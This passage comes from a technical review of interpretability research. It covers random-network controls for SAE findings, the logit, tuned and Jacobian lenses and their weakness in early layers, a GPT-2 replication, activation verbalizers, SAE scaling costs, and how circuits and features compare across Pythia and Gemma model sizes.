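This keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Replacing $h$ with the edited reconstruction would discard that part, and the resulting damage could be mistaken for an effect of the latent. Even an edit that avoids this problem can mislead by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, so it should be compared with edits of the same size in other directions.

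### Early-layer findings after the controls

A high share of labelled latents in a model's first layers is weak evidence of what the model has learned, and so is good reconstruction. Random transformers can also produce high scores, and we would expect them to produce single-token latents.

Successful probes also need a random baseline, because an untrained attention layer still mixes earlier tokens into each position. A probe might therefore distinguish "social security" from "national security" even in a random network. Neurons detected compound words better than random directions did, which is stronger evidence of learned features. But an untrained MLP also applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so its neurons might outperform random directions too. Repeating the comparison on a randomly initialized Pythia model would show how much of the difference comes from training.

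Findings about relations between particular tokens hold up much better against random controls. Random embeddings would not place "cat" near "Cat", and a random attention matrix would not rank the usual first halves of words above other tokens. The random matrix's AUROC would average about 0.5, whereas Kamoda and colleagues measured 0.88 for one head in GPT-2 small.

These controls cast the least doubt on results from interventions that change a trained model's predictions in a specific way. In Busigin and Pinter's patching experiments, an attention output from the paired word made the model's prediction match the paired word's far more often than an output from an unrelated word did. Token identity in a random network cannot explain that difference. Chang and Bergen's removal experiments hold up for the same reason, but the architecture may partly determine where their bigram weights are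 located.

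## Why early layers do not translate into words

A language model can write a plausible label even for a latent from a random network. A lens instead labels an activation with the vocabulary of the model under study, by converting the activation into a score for each token. In the middle layers of large models, the highest-scoring tokens often name what the model is processing. In the first third of the layers, they are mostly noise, either because the lens fails there or because those layers contain nothing that the model could express in words.

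### Three lenses

The oldest of these tools is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist published in 2020. It skips all the remaining layers and applies the model's final normalization and unembedding directly to the activation $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$ (written here as a column, so the matrix stands on the left):

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

This works only if the model already stores a concept along the same direction it will have at the output. The assumption is reasonable near the end of the network, where few layers are left to change that direction.

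The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a trained matrix and a trained constant vector for each layer:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens can therefore correct for a change of coordinates that a linear map can undo. But training also rewards using anything in the activation that correlates with the final prediction, whether or not the later layers use it.

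A team at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its matrix comes from the model's own derivatives, with no training:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

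Each entry of the derivative measures how much one number in a final vector would change if one number in the activation changed slightly. The team averaged these derivatives over 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$, and all positions $t' \ge t$. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens becomes the logit lens. The J-lens relies on the assumptions that the effect of small changes is a good guide to the effect of the whole activation, and that the average over many contexts is a good guide to any one of them.

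The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would tend to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the J-lens to study how models recognize danger, warns against treating them as a prediction of the next token. The difference is clear when a model has to infer an intermediate fact without writing it out. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) used the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". To answer it, a model has to infer Italy, which the prompt never mentions. A J-lens on the middle layers of Qwen3.6-27B recovered "Italy". The Anthropic team found that the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer on such prompts.

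### The first third of Claude

The Anthropic team worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so "layer 38" means 38% of the way through the model. In GPT-2 small, the same depth would fall between the fourth and fifth of the 12 layers, just past the base level.

One of their measures is the excess kurtosis of a readout's scores $s_i$ over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, with mean $\bar{s}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

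$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\left(\frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3$$

The excess kurtosis of token scores is zero if they follow a bell curve, and about 4.3 if 25 of 50,000 tokens stand out from the curve by 10 standard deviations. In Claude, it stayed near zero through the first third of the layers and then rose, so no tokens clearly stood out in the early readouts.

Another measure, occupancy, estimates how many words an activation holds. The J-lens gives each token a direction, a row of $W_U J_\ell$. The team approximated each activation with a sum of these directions, adding more until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. Occupancy was near zero in the first third of the layers and then levelled off at about 25 for a typical position. Even in the middle layers, those 25 or so directions never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random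 directions explained.

The remaining measures changed at about the same depth. In the early layers, the top token of the readout almost never matched the model's next token, and it did not persist from one position to the next more often than chance. The directions for different tokens were also concentrated in a small part of the space. If the directions for "cat" and "treaty" are nearly parallel, the lens can hardly separate the two, whatever the activation contains.

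This crowding shows why the measures can't settle the question, even together. They all depend on $J_\ell$, so a poor $J_\ell$ would make all of them unreliable. The team leaves two explanations open. The lens may fail in the early layers and miss content that is there, or those layers may contain no verbalizable content that a linear method could read and that affects the output.

### Mixing two countries

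To find out whether the boundary was a product of the lens, the Anthropic team ran an experiment that can do without one. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two:

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They used 16 pairs of countries, each with a single-token name, and 40 sentences. For each mixture they recorded the activation $h_\alpha$ at every layer and calculated how far it lay along the line from pure $B$ to pure $A$:

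$$s = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_0)\cdot(h_1 - h_0)}{\lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert^2}$$

In the early layers, $s$ rose smoothly with $\alpha$, so a mixture with 40% of country $A$ lay roughly 40% of the way along the line. From about layer 38 onwards, the activation stayed close to one country's end of the line and switched abruptly to the other's at some threshold.

This is good evidence that something in Claude changes at about the depth where the readouts become coherent, but much weaker evidence that the early layers hold nothing that can be put into words. Before the first layer, $s$ equals $\alpha$ by construction, and the embedding remains in the residual stream as one term of the sum. The response should therefore be gradual at first, whether or not the country could be put into words. Mixed embeddings are also unlike any input the model received in training.

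The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that the first third is empty. When the team applied the J-lens, neither country ranked high in the very first layers. An unmixed country began to appear in the readout a few layers later, well before layer 38, but the mixtures did not appear until layer 38.

Since the main measurement needs no lens, it would be easy to repeat on GPT-2 small or Pythia-160M. A sharp switch at about the same relative depth would suggest that small models have a similar boundary.

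### Changing coordinates and cancelling effects

A two-dimensional example shows how the logit lens can miss a concept that the J-lens finds. Suppose an early layer stores "cat" as (1, 0), the later layers rotate every vector by 90 degrees, and the unembedding vector for "cat" is (0, 1). The logit lens gives "cat" a score of 0, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles. The J-lens applies the rotation first and gives "cat" a score of 1.

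*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarizes earlier evidence that real models change coordinates across layers. The more layers separate two activations, the less similar their patterns of variation are. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, favours certain tokens, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

Now suppose that the later layers rotate the vector clockwise in half of all contexts and anticlockwise in the other half. The average of the two rotations is

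$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The J-lens then returns nothing for any activation, although the later layers use "cat" every time.

Wang and Reid found this kind of cancellation in all three models they studied. Close to the output, the derivatives from different prompts agree. Across tens of layers, the response depends more on the prompt, so much of it averages out. In Qwen3.6-27B, 39 layers before the output, the matrix had shrunk to 0.46 on a scale where the identity matrix scores 1, and the readout's top token matched the model's only 2% of the time. "Italy" was still readable there because a few directions have much the same effect in every prompt. Wang and Reid therefore trust a readout if it ranks the expected concept far above chance and if editing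 the activation along that concept's direction changes the model's behaviour. They do not test a lens by its overall agreement with the model's output.

Their work also includes a clear case of a lens failing to show content that was present. Ouro-2.6B runs the same 48 layers four times. A J-lens aimed at the final output returned punctuation throughout the first three passes, but separate lenses aimed at the end of each pass returned meaningful content from the second pass on. Part of the cause is specific to Ouro. Its training makes the end of every pass directly readable, so the model has to re-encode its content before the next pass. Ouro shows that a noisy readout is poor evidence that the first layers of an ordinary transformer lack hidden words, though it does not show that those layers hold any.

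*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes one remedy, a variant called the J++-lens that sorts a layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the derivatives within each cluster instead of across all of them. It then combines the eight resulting matrices with weights that can be negative, so opposite effects need not cancel. The J++-lens is meant mainly for detecting backdoors that someone has trained into a model, rather than for interpreting early layers.

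### Two mathematical accounts

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compare the J-lens with the best possible linear prediction of the final vectors. If $y$ is the average of the present and future final vectors, the best matrix in the least-squares sense is

$$W^* = \text{Cov}(y, h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The average derivative equals the best linear map $W^*$ exactly when the activations follow a normal distribution. For other distributions, the two can differ. Let $y = h^3$. If $h$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the best linear slope are both 3. If $h$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average slope is still 3, but the best linear slope is 1.

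Even the best linear map can miss information that a representation contains. If $y = h^2$ and $h$ is normal with mean zero, the best linear fit has a slope of zero, although $h$ determines $y$ completely. Yan and colleagues measured the errors from nonlinearity and from non-normal activations in Qwen3-8B. Both were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output. They suggest this explains the noisy readouts in early layers.

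They also found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the derivatives. With a J-lens built from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the expected unspoken concepts appeared at an average of 22.1 points per prompt, up from 18.7. These counts combine all layers, so they don't show whether results improved in the early ones.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object to the appeal to normal distributions, because transformer activations are far from normal. In their account, the strength with which the J-lens picks up a direction $v$ is a product of three factors:

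$$\lVert J v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect that a small push along $v$ has on the output. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The factor $\rho_\tau$ is high if the effect is similar at all later positions, and $\rho_c$ is high if it is similar in all contexts.

If this account is right, the J-lens is badly suited to much of what the first layers represent. The topic of a document affects hundreds of later tokens in a similar way, so $\rho_\tau$ is high. Word type, by contrast, changes quickly from token to token, as Ostrow and colleagues note. Suppose a noun direction pushes the output by +1 at the next position and by −1 at the one after. Each effect has size 1, but their average is 0, so the J-lens does not detect the direction.

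One proposed family of lenses multiplies the effect at distance $\tau$ by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$ before averaging. With $\omega = \pi$, the multipliers alternate between −1 and +1, and the lens recovers the noun direction at full strength. These lenses have so far been demonstrated on a toy task. Trying them on the first layers of GPT-2 or Pythia would directly test whether the ordinary J-lens misses features that affect only nearby tokens.

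Ostrow and colleagues' account also implies that the J-lens can favour a direction that explains hardly any of the variance in the activations. This fits the small share the Anthropic team measured, and it means a lens may leave out most of an activation even where it works well.

### Content without a one-word name

Barez and colleagues say one of the J-lens's main limitations is that it works with single tokens, which rules out features such as the second half of a split word.

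A property can have a name and still not be verbalizable. The Anthropic team gave Claude a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked for the next word, Claude answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the J-lens readout. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, words related to adjectives appeared in the readout at three positions in the same passage. Claude's answer fit the grammar both times, so in the first case it had represented and used the property without putting it in a form that it could report.

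In another experiment, the team recorded Claude's activations for concepts and split each activation into the part that lens directions could reproduce and the rest. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. They then asked Claude to think of something from a category and name it, and tried to swap in another item. Swapping along the first part brought the new item into Claude's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the rest.

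These experiments concern Claude's middle layers, but they make the second explanation more plausible for the early ones. The grammatical information that probes find near the input could be real, and the model could use it, even if none of it is in verbalizable form. In a comparison of the J-lens with SAE latents, most latents lay outside the space that the lens covers, and those outside it were mainly about syntax and other low-level processing.

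### Outlier dimensions and common tokens

Ostrow and colleagues point out that a few numbers in a transformer's activations can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. GPT-2 small has three well-known such dimensions. They interfere with a lens partly through normalization. If one of 768 numbers is 1,000 and the others are around 1, the standard deviation is about 36, so dividing by it shrinks the others to about 0.03. The readout then depends mostly on the unembedding weights for that one dimension, so it will look much the same for every input.

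Lens outputs are also biased toward common tokens. GPT-2's final normalization adds a learned constant to every vector, and the unembedding turns this constant into a fixed bonus for each token, whatever the activation was. In GPT-2 small, the bonus has a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of a token's frequency. A lens that has extracted nothing from the activation will therefore favour commas and words like "the", and it can appear to predict fairly well because the next token is often a common one.

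### The J-lens on GPT-2

Both distortions appeared in an informal replication on GPT-2 by a self-described beginner working without a graphics card. The test used 60 new prompts and recorded how high the logit lens and the J-lens each ranked the model's top prediction for the next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and the two nearly tied at the other layer (ranks of 220 and 221). In GPT-2 small, the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43, while the J-lens's was in the thousands in the early layers and fell below 100 only at the end.

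A programming error is unlikely to be the cause. With $J_\ell$ set to the identity, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed derivatives matched direct measurements to within about one part in a million.

The number of prompts is a more serious concern. The first fit used 30 sequences, while Anthropic used 1,000. A second fit with 150 gave almost the same result, and *Silent Alarm* recommends 100 prompts. However, in a separate informal analysis of GPT-2 medium, the error in $J_\ell$ was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, and it fell with the square root of the number of prompts. Layer 4 would then need about 16 times as many prompts as layer 20 to be equally accurate. Too few prompts could explain some of the damage in the early layers, but less easily the losses in the later ones.

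Next-token scoring is also the wrong test for this lens. Barez and colleagues explain that the logit and tuned lenses mainly estimate the next token, while the J-lens describes how an activation influences the output more broadly. Wang and Reid's lens on Qwen would also have failed a next-token test, even though it recovered "Italy". The replication did run a test closer to the J-lens's purpose, scoring tokens up to five positions later at layer 9 of GPT-2 small. In that test, the J-lens gave the correct tokens probabilities thousands of times lower than the logit lens did. But these tokens still occurred in the text and were not unspoken concepts, and nobody edited activations along the lens directions to see what changed. GPT-2 small may also be too weak to solve many riddles that involve an unspoken step.

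Without the frequency bonus, the logit lens's median rank at the lowest layer worsened from 43 to 910, so its apparent accuracy there came largely from favouring common tokens. The J-lens's median rank worsened from 2,759 to 40,992. A random ordering of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a median rank of about 25,000, so the J-lens ranked the correct tokens considerably lower than chance. Sampling noise alone would not be expected to cause this.

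The beginning of each text seems to be part of the problem. Leaving the first 16 positions out of the fit, as Wang and Reid did following the original recipe, improved the J-lens's average rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 1,937. Leaving out 32 improved it to 408. GPT-2's first position is an attention sink, so its derivatives could easily distort the fitted average. Even with these positions left out, the J-lens lost at every layer.

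Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$ made the lens score ahead at 7 of 11 layers, even though its output barely depended on the input. Across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ranked first, all of them fillers such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries belonged to two of GPT-2's outlier dimensions.

The analysis of GPT-2 medium also found the J-lens worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token. A few dominant directions were about ten times as strong as the part of the signal that passes straight through the residual stream, and they favoured grammar and punctuation. The remedy there was to replace the matrix with

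$$J_\ell + \lambda I.$$

As $\lambda$ grows, the mixture approaches the logit lens, so matching the logit lens does not show that the Jacobian helps. At layer 12 of 24, the mixture scored slightly higher than the logit lens alone (0.294 against 0.275). This is weak evidence that the Jacobian adds something, but some of the tests used only 32 samples, and layer 12 is well beyond the base level.

### Do GPT-2's shared embeddings explain it?

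GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so its residual stream starts out in the output's coordinates. This might give the logit lens an unusual advantage.

Sharing the input and output embedding matrices cannot by itself explain why the logit lens works better on GPT-2, because BLOOM and OPT also share them and the lens fails on both. Sharing also should not help much with next-token scores at the very bottom of GPT-2, where the activation is most similar to the embedding of the current token, which is rarely also the next one. Chang and Bergen's measurements suggest a different advantage. In GPT-2 large, the first layer already turned the activation a good part of the way towards the final vector, so the lens's assumption that activations are in output coordinates is closer to true.

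Sharing one matrix for embedding and unembedding would also not explain why the J-lens did worse than random once the frequency bonus was removed. Running both lenses on Pythia-160M would be a good way to separate the possibilities, because it has the same width and number of layers as GPT-2 small but separate matrices for embedding and unembedding. The comparison should use a fit that leaves out the first positions and a score that removes the frequency bonus.

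The Anthropic team found the logit lens useful on Claude, where it captured much of the same structure as the J-lens, though less reliably in earlier layers. The GPT-2 results contradict the team's claim that the J-lens improves on the logit lens well before the final layers, but only for this family of models and this kind of score.

### Larger open models and the early block

The J-lens has done better on larger open models. Wang and Reid repeated the Anthropic experiments on Qwen3.6-27B with 1,000 prompts and used it as a baseline for two looped models, Ouro and Huginn. In both looped models they found verbalizable content that they could use to steer the output. They also report that two of their results, obtained by listing the eight highest-scoring tokens, disappeared when they measured the contents with the more careful decomposition that the Anthropic team uses for occupancy.

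An informal analysis of Gemma 4 31B supports the division into bands but raises doubts about what the early band means. The Anthropic team had measured how similar the lens directions for different tokens are to one another at each layer, then compared these patterns between layers. In the first third of Claude's layers, the patterns all looked alike, forming a block, and Gemma had a similar one. But Gemma's strongest early direction raised the scores of a huge number of tokens by a tiny amount each, and much of the total increase went to tokens that never occurred in the test text.

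The measure counts every token in the vocabulary equally, however unlikely the model is to produce it, so tokens that hardly ever occur can dominate the comparison. According to the analysis, the early layers' apparent uniformity is an artifact in Gemma and probably in Claude too, although nobody outside Anthropic can check this for Claude. Leaving out Gemma's final normalization, which shrinks some directions about 30 times as much as others, also made a handful of unimportant directions look dominant.

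Its author describes the work on Gemma as unfinished, so it should count as a caution. If the work is right, the uniform early block is not evidence that the early layers share a common, wordless format. The country experiment is unaffected, because its main measurement uses neither the lens nor the vocabulary.

### Explanations in whole sentences

A language model that describes activations in sentences can express things that no single token can. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through another model. The oracles did substantially worse on activations from 0% and 10%. As with the J-lens, this is probably because the early layers contain less of the relevant information and because the oracles were not trained on activations from that depth.

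*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports training and testing on activations from six layers of Qwen3-4B, from layer 3 to layer 33. Training worked at every depth, but the early layers still gave weaker descriptions, and layer 27 gave the best. Because the training included early layers, lack of familiarity with them is unlikely to be the whole reason their descriptions were weaker.

The depth at which content becomes readable varies a lot between models. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested whether a secret word could be read from each layer of four models. In Qwen3-8B, the word became readable at layer 9. In Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle did no better than chance before layer 28 of 64, even though its training had included activations from a quarter of the way through. In Gemma 2 9B, the readable region ran from about 24% to 50% of the depth, so it began inside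 the base level. But a secret word is a poor stand-in for most early content, because the model has to represent the word without reading it from the prompt.

Natural language autoencoders do not need questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions include false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training does not make these claims rarer. Other fluent explainers also produce false claims.

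One such autoencoder found some content more easily in early layers, although it was trained only on layer 24. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers tested it on models trained to keep a secret word in mind. For six of the words, including "snow", "ship" and "moon", it named the word more reliably from an early activation than from one at layer 24. It also described a concept injected at layer 12 better from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, which is unsurprising because the concept had only just entered the network. The secret-word results are more informative because they show that words can be present and readable early on, at least in models trained this way.

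The closest test to a small model's early layers used SAE latents instead of whole activations. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, inserted the direction of a latent into a Gemma 3 model and trained the layers above to describe it. They counted how often the description agreed with an existing label from Neuronpedia. With 12,000 training examples, and on latents that met the same quality standard as the training set, the results were:

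| Model | Earliest layer tested | Agreement | Latest layer tested | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7 | 19.6% | 22 | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 32.9% | 29 | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16 | 48.1% | 53 | 24.5% |

Earlier layers did better here, the opposite of the pattern seen with the lenses. Meng and colleagues suggest this is because a direction inserted early has more layers left to process it. They add that each layer had a different SAE with different latents. Agreement with a label also doesn't prove that the label is right.

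Some of the descriptions name things that a lens could not. One latent at layer 16 of the 27B model, about a quarter of the way through, responded to words beginning with "gu", such as "guarana" and "Gucci", and the model described it as "gu- prefix". The earliest layers Meng and colleagues tested are all at about that depth, so this method remains untested on the layers closest to the embeddings.

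## How results change with model size

When Meng and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to describe SAE latents, the 27B model's descriptions of early latents agreed with existing labels more often than the 1B model's did. By that measure, the larger model is easier to interpret. Other measures give the opposite result, partly because "does it scale?" can mean several things. It can mean whether a method still runs on a larger model with a practical amount of compute, whether structures found in a small model recur in a larger one, or whether a person ends up understanding as large a share of the larger model. The answers can differ. For example, OpenAI has trained an SAE on GPT-4, which shows that the method runs on a large model but not that anyone understands GPT-4 as well as GPT-2.

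### What a larger dictionary costs

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained top-k SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of OpenAI models of increasing size that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, including GPT-4 itself. They trained the largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens. The activations all came from late layers, three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through the others, so the exact figures may not hold in layers near the input.

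They divided each SAE's squared error by the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 1 means that the SAE is no better than that guess, and 0 means perfect reconstruction. For GPT-4, with $n$ latents of which $k$ are active at a time, the error roughly followed

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln n \,-\, 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}.$$

With 32 active latents, the formula simplifies to about $1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$. The table shows its values for several dictionary sizes, assuming it holds that far.

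| Latents | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The bottom row is a floor that holds for dictionaries of any size. Gao and colleagues did not expect one at first, but including it made the formula fit much better. They suggest that some of the activation may be unstructured noise, or may have a structure other than a sparse sum of directions. The formula applies only when $k$ is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the width of the model.

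Getting closer to the error floor takes a lot of compute. In GPT-4, the number of training tokens an SAE needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the dictionary size, so doubling the dictionary takes about 1.6 times as many tokens. Each token also takes about twice as much compute to process, which roughly triples the total. With 32 active latents, doubling removes about 11% of the error above the floor. Large dictionaries can also waste much of their capacity on dead latents, which never activate. In Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million latents, 12 million were live. Gao and colleagues kept the dead share to 7% in their largest SAE, partly by training dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed.

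With $k$ fixed at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 series needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of the 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute. A more common measure compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero, and by that measure the same SAE preserves 98.2% of the performance. But zeroing the whole residual stream harms predictions so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well, so a high percentage is weak evidence that an SAE for a large model is good.

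### Public dictionaries, layer by layer

Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so most researchers use ones that others have released. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, which covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models, and later Gemma Scope 2. Llama Scope covers Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen-Scope covers the Qwen3 family. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 14 graphics processors to train another set for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For the 8B model, they released SAEs for only the first nine layers, all of which are within the base level.

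In Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, they replaced activations in the residual stream with reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. The results near the input were odd. The model kept most of its performance in the first two layers, much less in layers 2 to 4 (counting from zero), and gradually more from layer 5 onwards. SAEs on the MLP outputs showed the same pattern. Explained variance was substantial at every depth, so someone who checked only that figure would have missed the dip.

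He and colleagues suggest that the first layers hold simple local features, which are easy to reconstruct, and that layers 2 to 4 mix features more heavily. Token identity, which an SAE can easily learn, may also explain much of the good results in the first two layers. The dip occurs at about the depth where models with rotary position encoding finish assembling two-piece words. A link is plausible, and measuring the damage separately on split and unsplit words could test it.

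Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched about two million latents in Llama 3.2 1B for ones that respond mainly to one of 15 languages. They found 540, mostly in the middle and late layers. Latents that respond to nine or more of the languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. Gemma 2 2B and 9B showed a similar trend for latents specific to one language.

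General detectors of a language appear in late layers, at least in the MLP outputs that these SAEs describe. Early layers may still contain latents specific to one language, but the search criteria excluded most of those one would expect to find there. A latent had to respond to more than 10% of the tokens in a language, and a latent for a single French word responds to far fewer.

### The same circuits in larger Pythia models

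Pythia is the easiest model family for studying whether the same structures recur across sizes, because its models were all trained on the same text. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits of attention heads and MLPs in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

In one task, which Franco and colleagues also used, the model has to name Mary as the person John gives a drink to. Tigges and colleagues ran the model on such a sentence but replaced the activations on most of its connections with those from a version in which Mary gives the drink, which favours the answer "John". If the untouched connections are enough to produce "Mary", they form a circuit. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. The other tasks were to choose a verb that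 agrees with its subject, a pronoun that fits a name, and a year later than a given year.

In the names task, some heads detect the repeated name, and others then steer attention away from it. A third group raises the score of the remaining name or lowers the score of the repeated one. Tigges and colleagues measured the share of the model's performance that depended on each step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, this share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. Pythia-70M never learned the task.

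The reported difference between model sizes is at the start of the circuit, the part that matters most for base-level research. The larger models use duplicate-token heads, which detect that the current token has occurred before, but Pythia-160M's circuit has none. The general method for choosing the name was therefore more consistent across sizes than the early heads that supply its input.

Individual heads are even less stable. One head in the fifth layer of Pythia-160M began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over the copying, and the model kept its ability. A claim about a specific head may therefore not hold for a later checkpoint of the same model, let alone for a larger model.

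Tigges and colleagues also report that larger models have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and the number of components of 0.60 to 0.90, depending on the task. The evidence is thin because Pythia has only six models between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the task with years meets that threshold. The largest of the six models also has about 20 times as many heads and MLPs as the smallest, so a circuit could grow while making up a smaller share of the model's components.

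### Similar predictions

Models of different sizes also make similar predictions at similar stages of training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares language models' word probabilities with simple statistics of their training text. In Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the probabilities first came to resemble word frequencies, then bigram statistics, then the statistics of longer sequences. Later in training, the larger models' probabilities moved further away from the statistics of short sequences.

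Chang and Bergen found that about 10 million weights are enough to reproduce bigram predictions, whatever the size of the model. That is 14% of the parameters in Pythia-70M but 1% of those in Pythia-1B. A researcher who fully understood the bigram weights would therefore understand a much smaller share of the larger model.

But similar predictions are poor evidence of similar internals. Michaelov and colleagues also trained a Pythia-style transformer and two models of other designs, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities the models gave to words correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher. Mamba and RWKV have no softmax attention heads, so they cannot have the same circuits as the transformer.

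### Carrying features from one model to another

A more direct test of shared structure is to move an activation from one model into another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran a text through the first layers of one model, converted the activation, and let a model of another size finish the computation. The conversion is a single matrix and a constant vector:

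$$h_{\text{large}} \approx h_{\text{small}}\,P + b$$

They trained one such map in each direction, mainly to match the other model's activations, with a penalty if the two maps did not undo each other. If the models represented unrelated things, or represented the same things in ways no linear map could relate, the second model would receive meaningless activations and predict badly. The table shows the loss on OpenWebText (lower is better), with the number of layers before the switch in brackets.

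| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M (3 of 6) and 160M (4 of 12) | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small (6 of 12) and medium (10 of 24) | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B (20 of 26) and 9B (33 of 42) | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Starting in GPT-2 small and finishing in GPT-2 medium worked as well as using GPT-2 small throughout. The Pythia combination did worse than either model alone, and its typical probability for the correct next token was less than half that of Pythia-160M. Chen and colleagues describe the results in general as close to the original models, which is too favorable for Pythia. Some features evidently carry over, along with a good deal of error.

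For each layer of the smaller model, Chen and colleagues picked the layer of the larger one whose activations correlated most strongly with it. The halfway point of Pythia-70M matched a point one third of the way through Pythia-160M, which is where the base level ends. The first third of the layers may therefore cover different stages of processing in models of different depths.

The maps can also carry an SAE from the small model to the large one. The large model's activation passes down through one map, the small model's SAE encodes and decodes it, and the other map takes the result back up. Since every step outside the activation function is linear, this amounts to a new SAE with weights

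$$W_e' = P_\downarrow W_e, \qquad W_d' = W_d P_\uparrow,$$

and adjusted biases. Such an SAE did clearly worse than one trained on the larger model. One reason is that a dictionary from Pythia-70M can detect and write features in at most 512 of Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions. It was a good starting point for further training, though. To explain about 90% of the variance in Pythia-160M, training from it took 30 to 50% less computation than training from scratch, including the cost of the maps but not of the original SAE.

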